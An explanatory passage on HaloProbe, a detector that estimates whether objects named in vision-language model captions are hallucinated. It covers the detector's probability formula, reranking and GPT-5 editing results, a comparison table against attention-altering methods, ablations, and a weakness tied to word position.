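A program that deletes words or chooses between captions needs well-calibrated probabilities, not just a ranking of patches. For example, about 80% of the objects it rates as 80% likely to be in the image should actually be there. An attention weight doesn't provide such a probability, because it is only a share of the model's attention.

HaloProbe, the detector that Zohrabi and colleagues built, estimates one from two parts. A network trained on balanced data uses the attention in each head and the model's confidence to produce $f$. A smaller network uses only the word's position and how often the caption repeats the object to produce $g$, the probability that an object in that place is real. The combined probability that the object is real is

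$$p=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

The same attention pattern can lead to opposite verdicts depending on a word's position in the caption. When the internal signals are unfavourable, with $f=0.2$, the result is 83% for an early word with $g=0.95$ but 27% for a late word with $g=0.6$.

To rerank captions, HaloProbe chooses among five continuations every 20 tokens. By default, one hallucinated object in a continuation cancels out ten real ones. HaloProbe can instead mark the suspect objects in a finished caption for GPT-5 to remove.

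The table compares these methods with two that alter attention during generation. It gives the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucination:

| Method | Reported by Wang and colleagues | Reported by Zohrabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| PAI (alters attention) | 29.8% | 34.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method (alters attention) | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Consistency check with both remedies | 26.8% | – |
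| HaloProbe, reranking | – | 25.2% |
| HaloProbe, editing by GPT-5 | – | 17.6% |

Large reductions are evidently possible without changing the model's attention, but the table doesn't show that checking the output is generally better. Reranking only ties with Jiang and colleagues' method, whose score differs by seven points between the two columns. Zohrabi and colleagues ran PAI themselves but took the figure for Jiang and colleagues' method from its original paper. HaloProbe was also trained on labelled MSCOCO captions, an advantage that the two attention methods lack. Editing has the clearest lead, and it also worked in newer models, lowering the share from 24.8% to 12.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% in InternVL3.5.

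Attention contributes little to the reranking result. With the full detector, 25.2% of captions still contained a hallucination. Removing the attention from separate heads raised this to 26.4%, a difference of six captions in 500, while removing position and repetition raised it to 29.2%.

Because HaloProbe relies on position, its probabilities could also be wrong for other prompts. If a prompt asks for the least obvious objects first, hallucinations move to the start of the caption, where HaloProbe has learned to rate objects as more likely to be real. In the example above, a doubtful word would get 83% when 27% might be closer to the truth, and it would stay in the caption.
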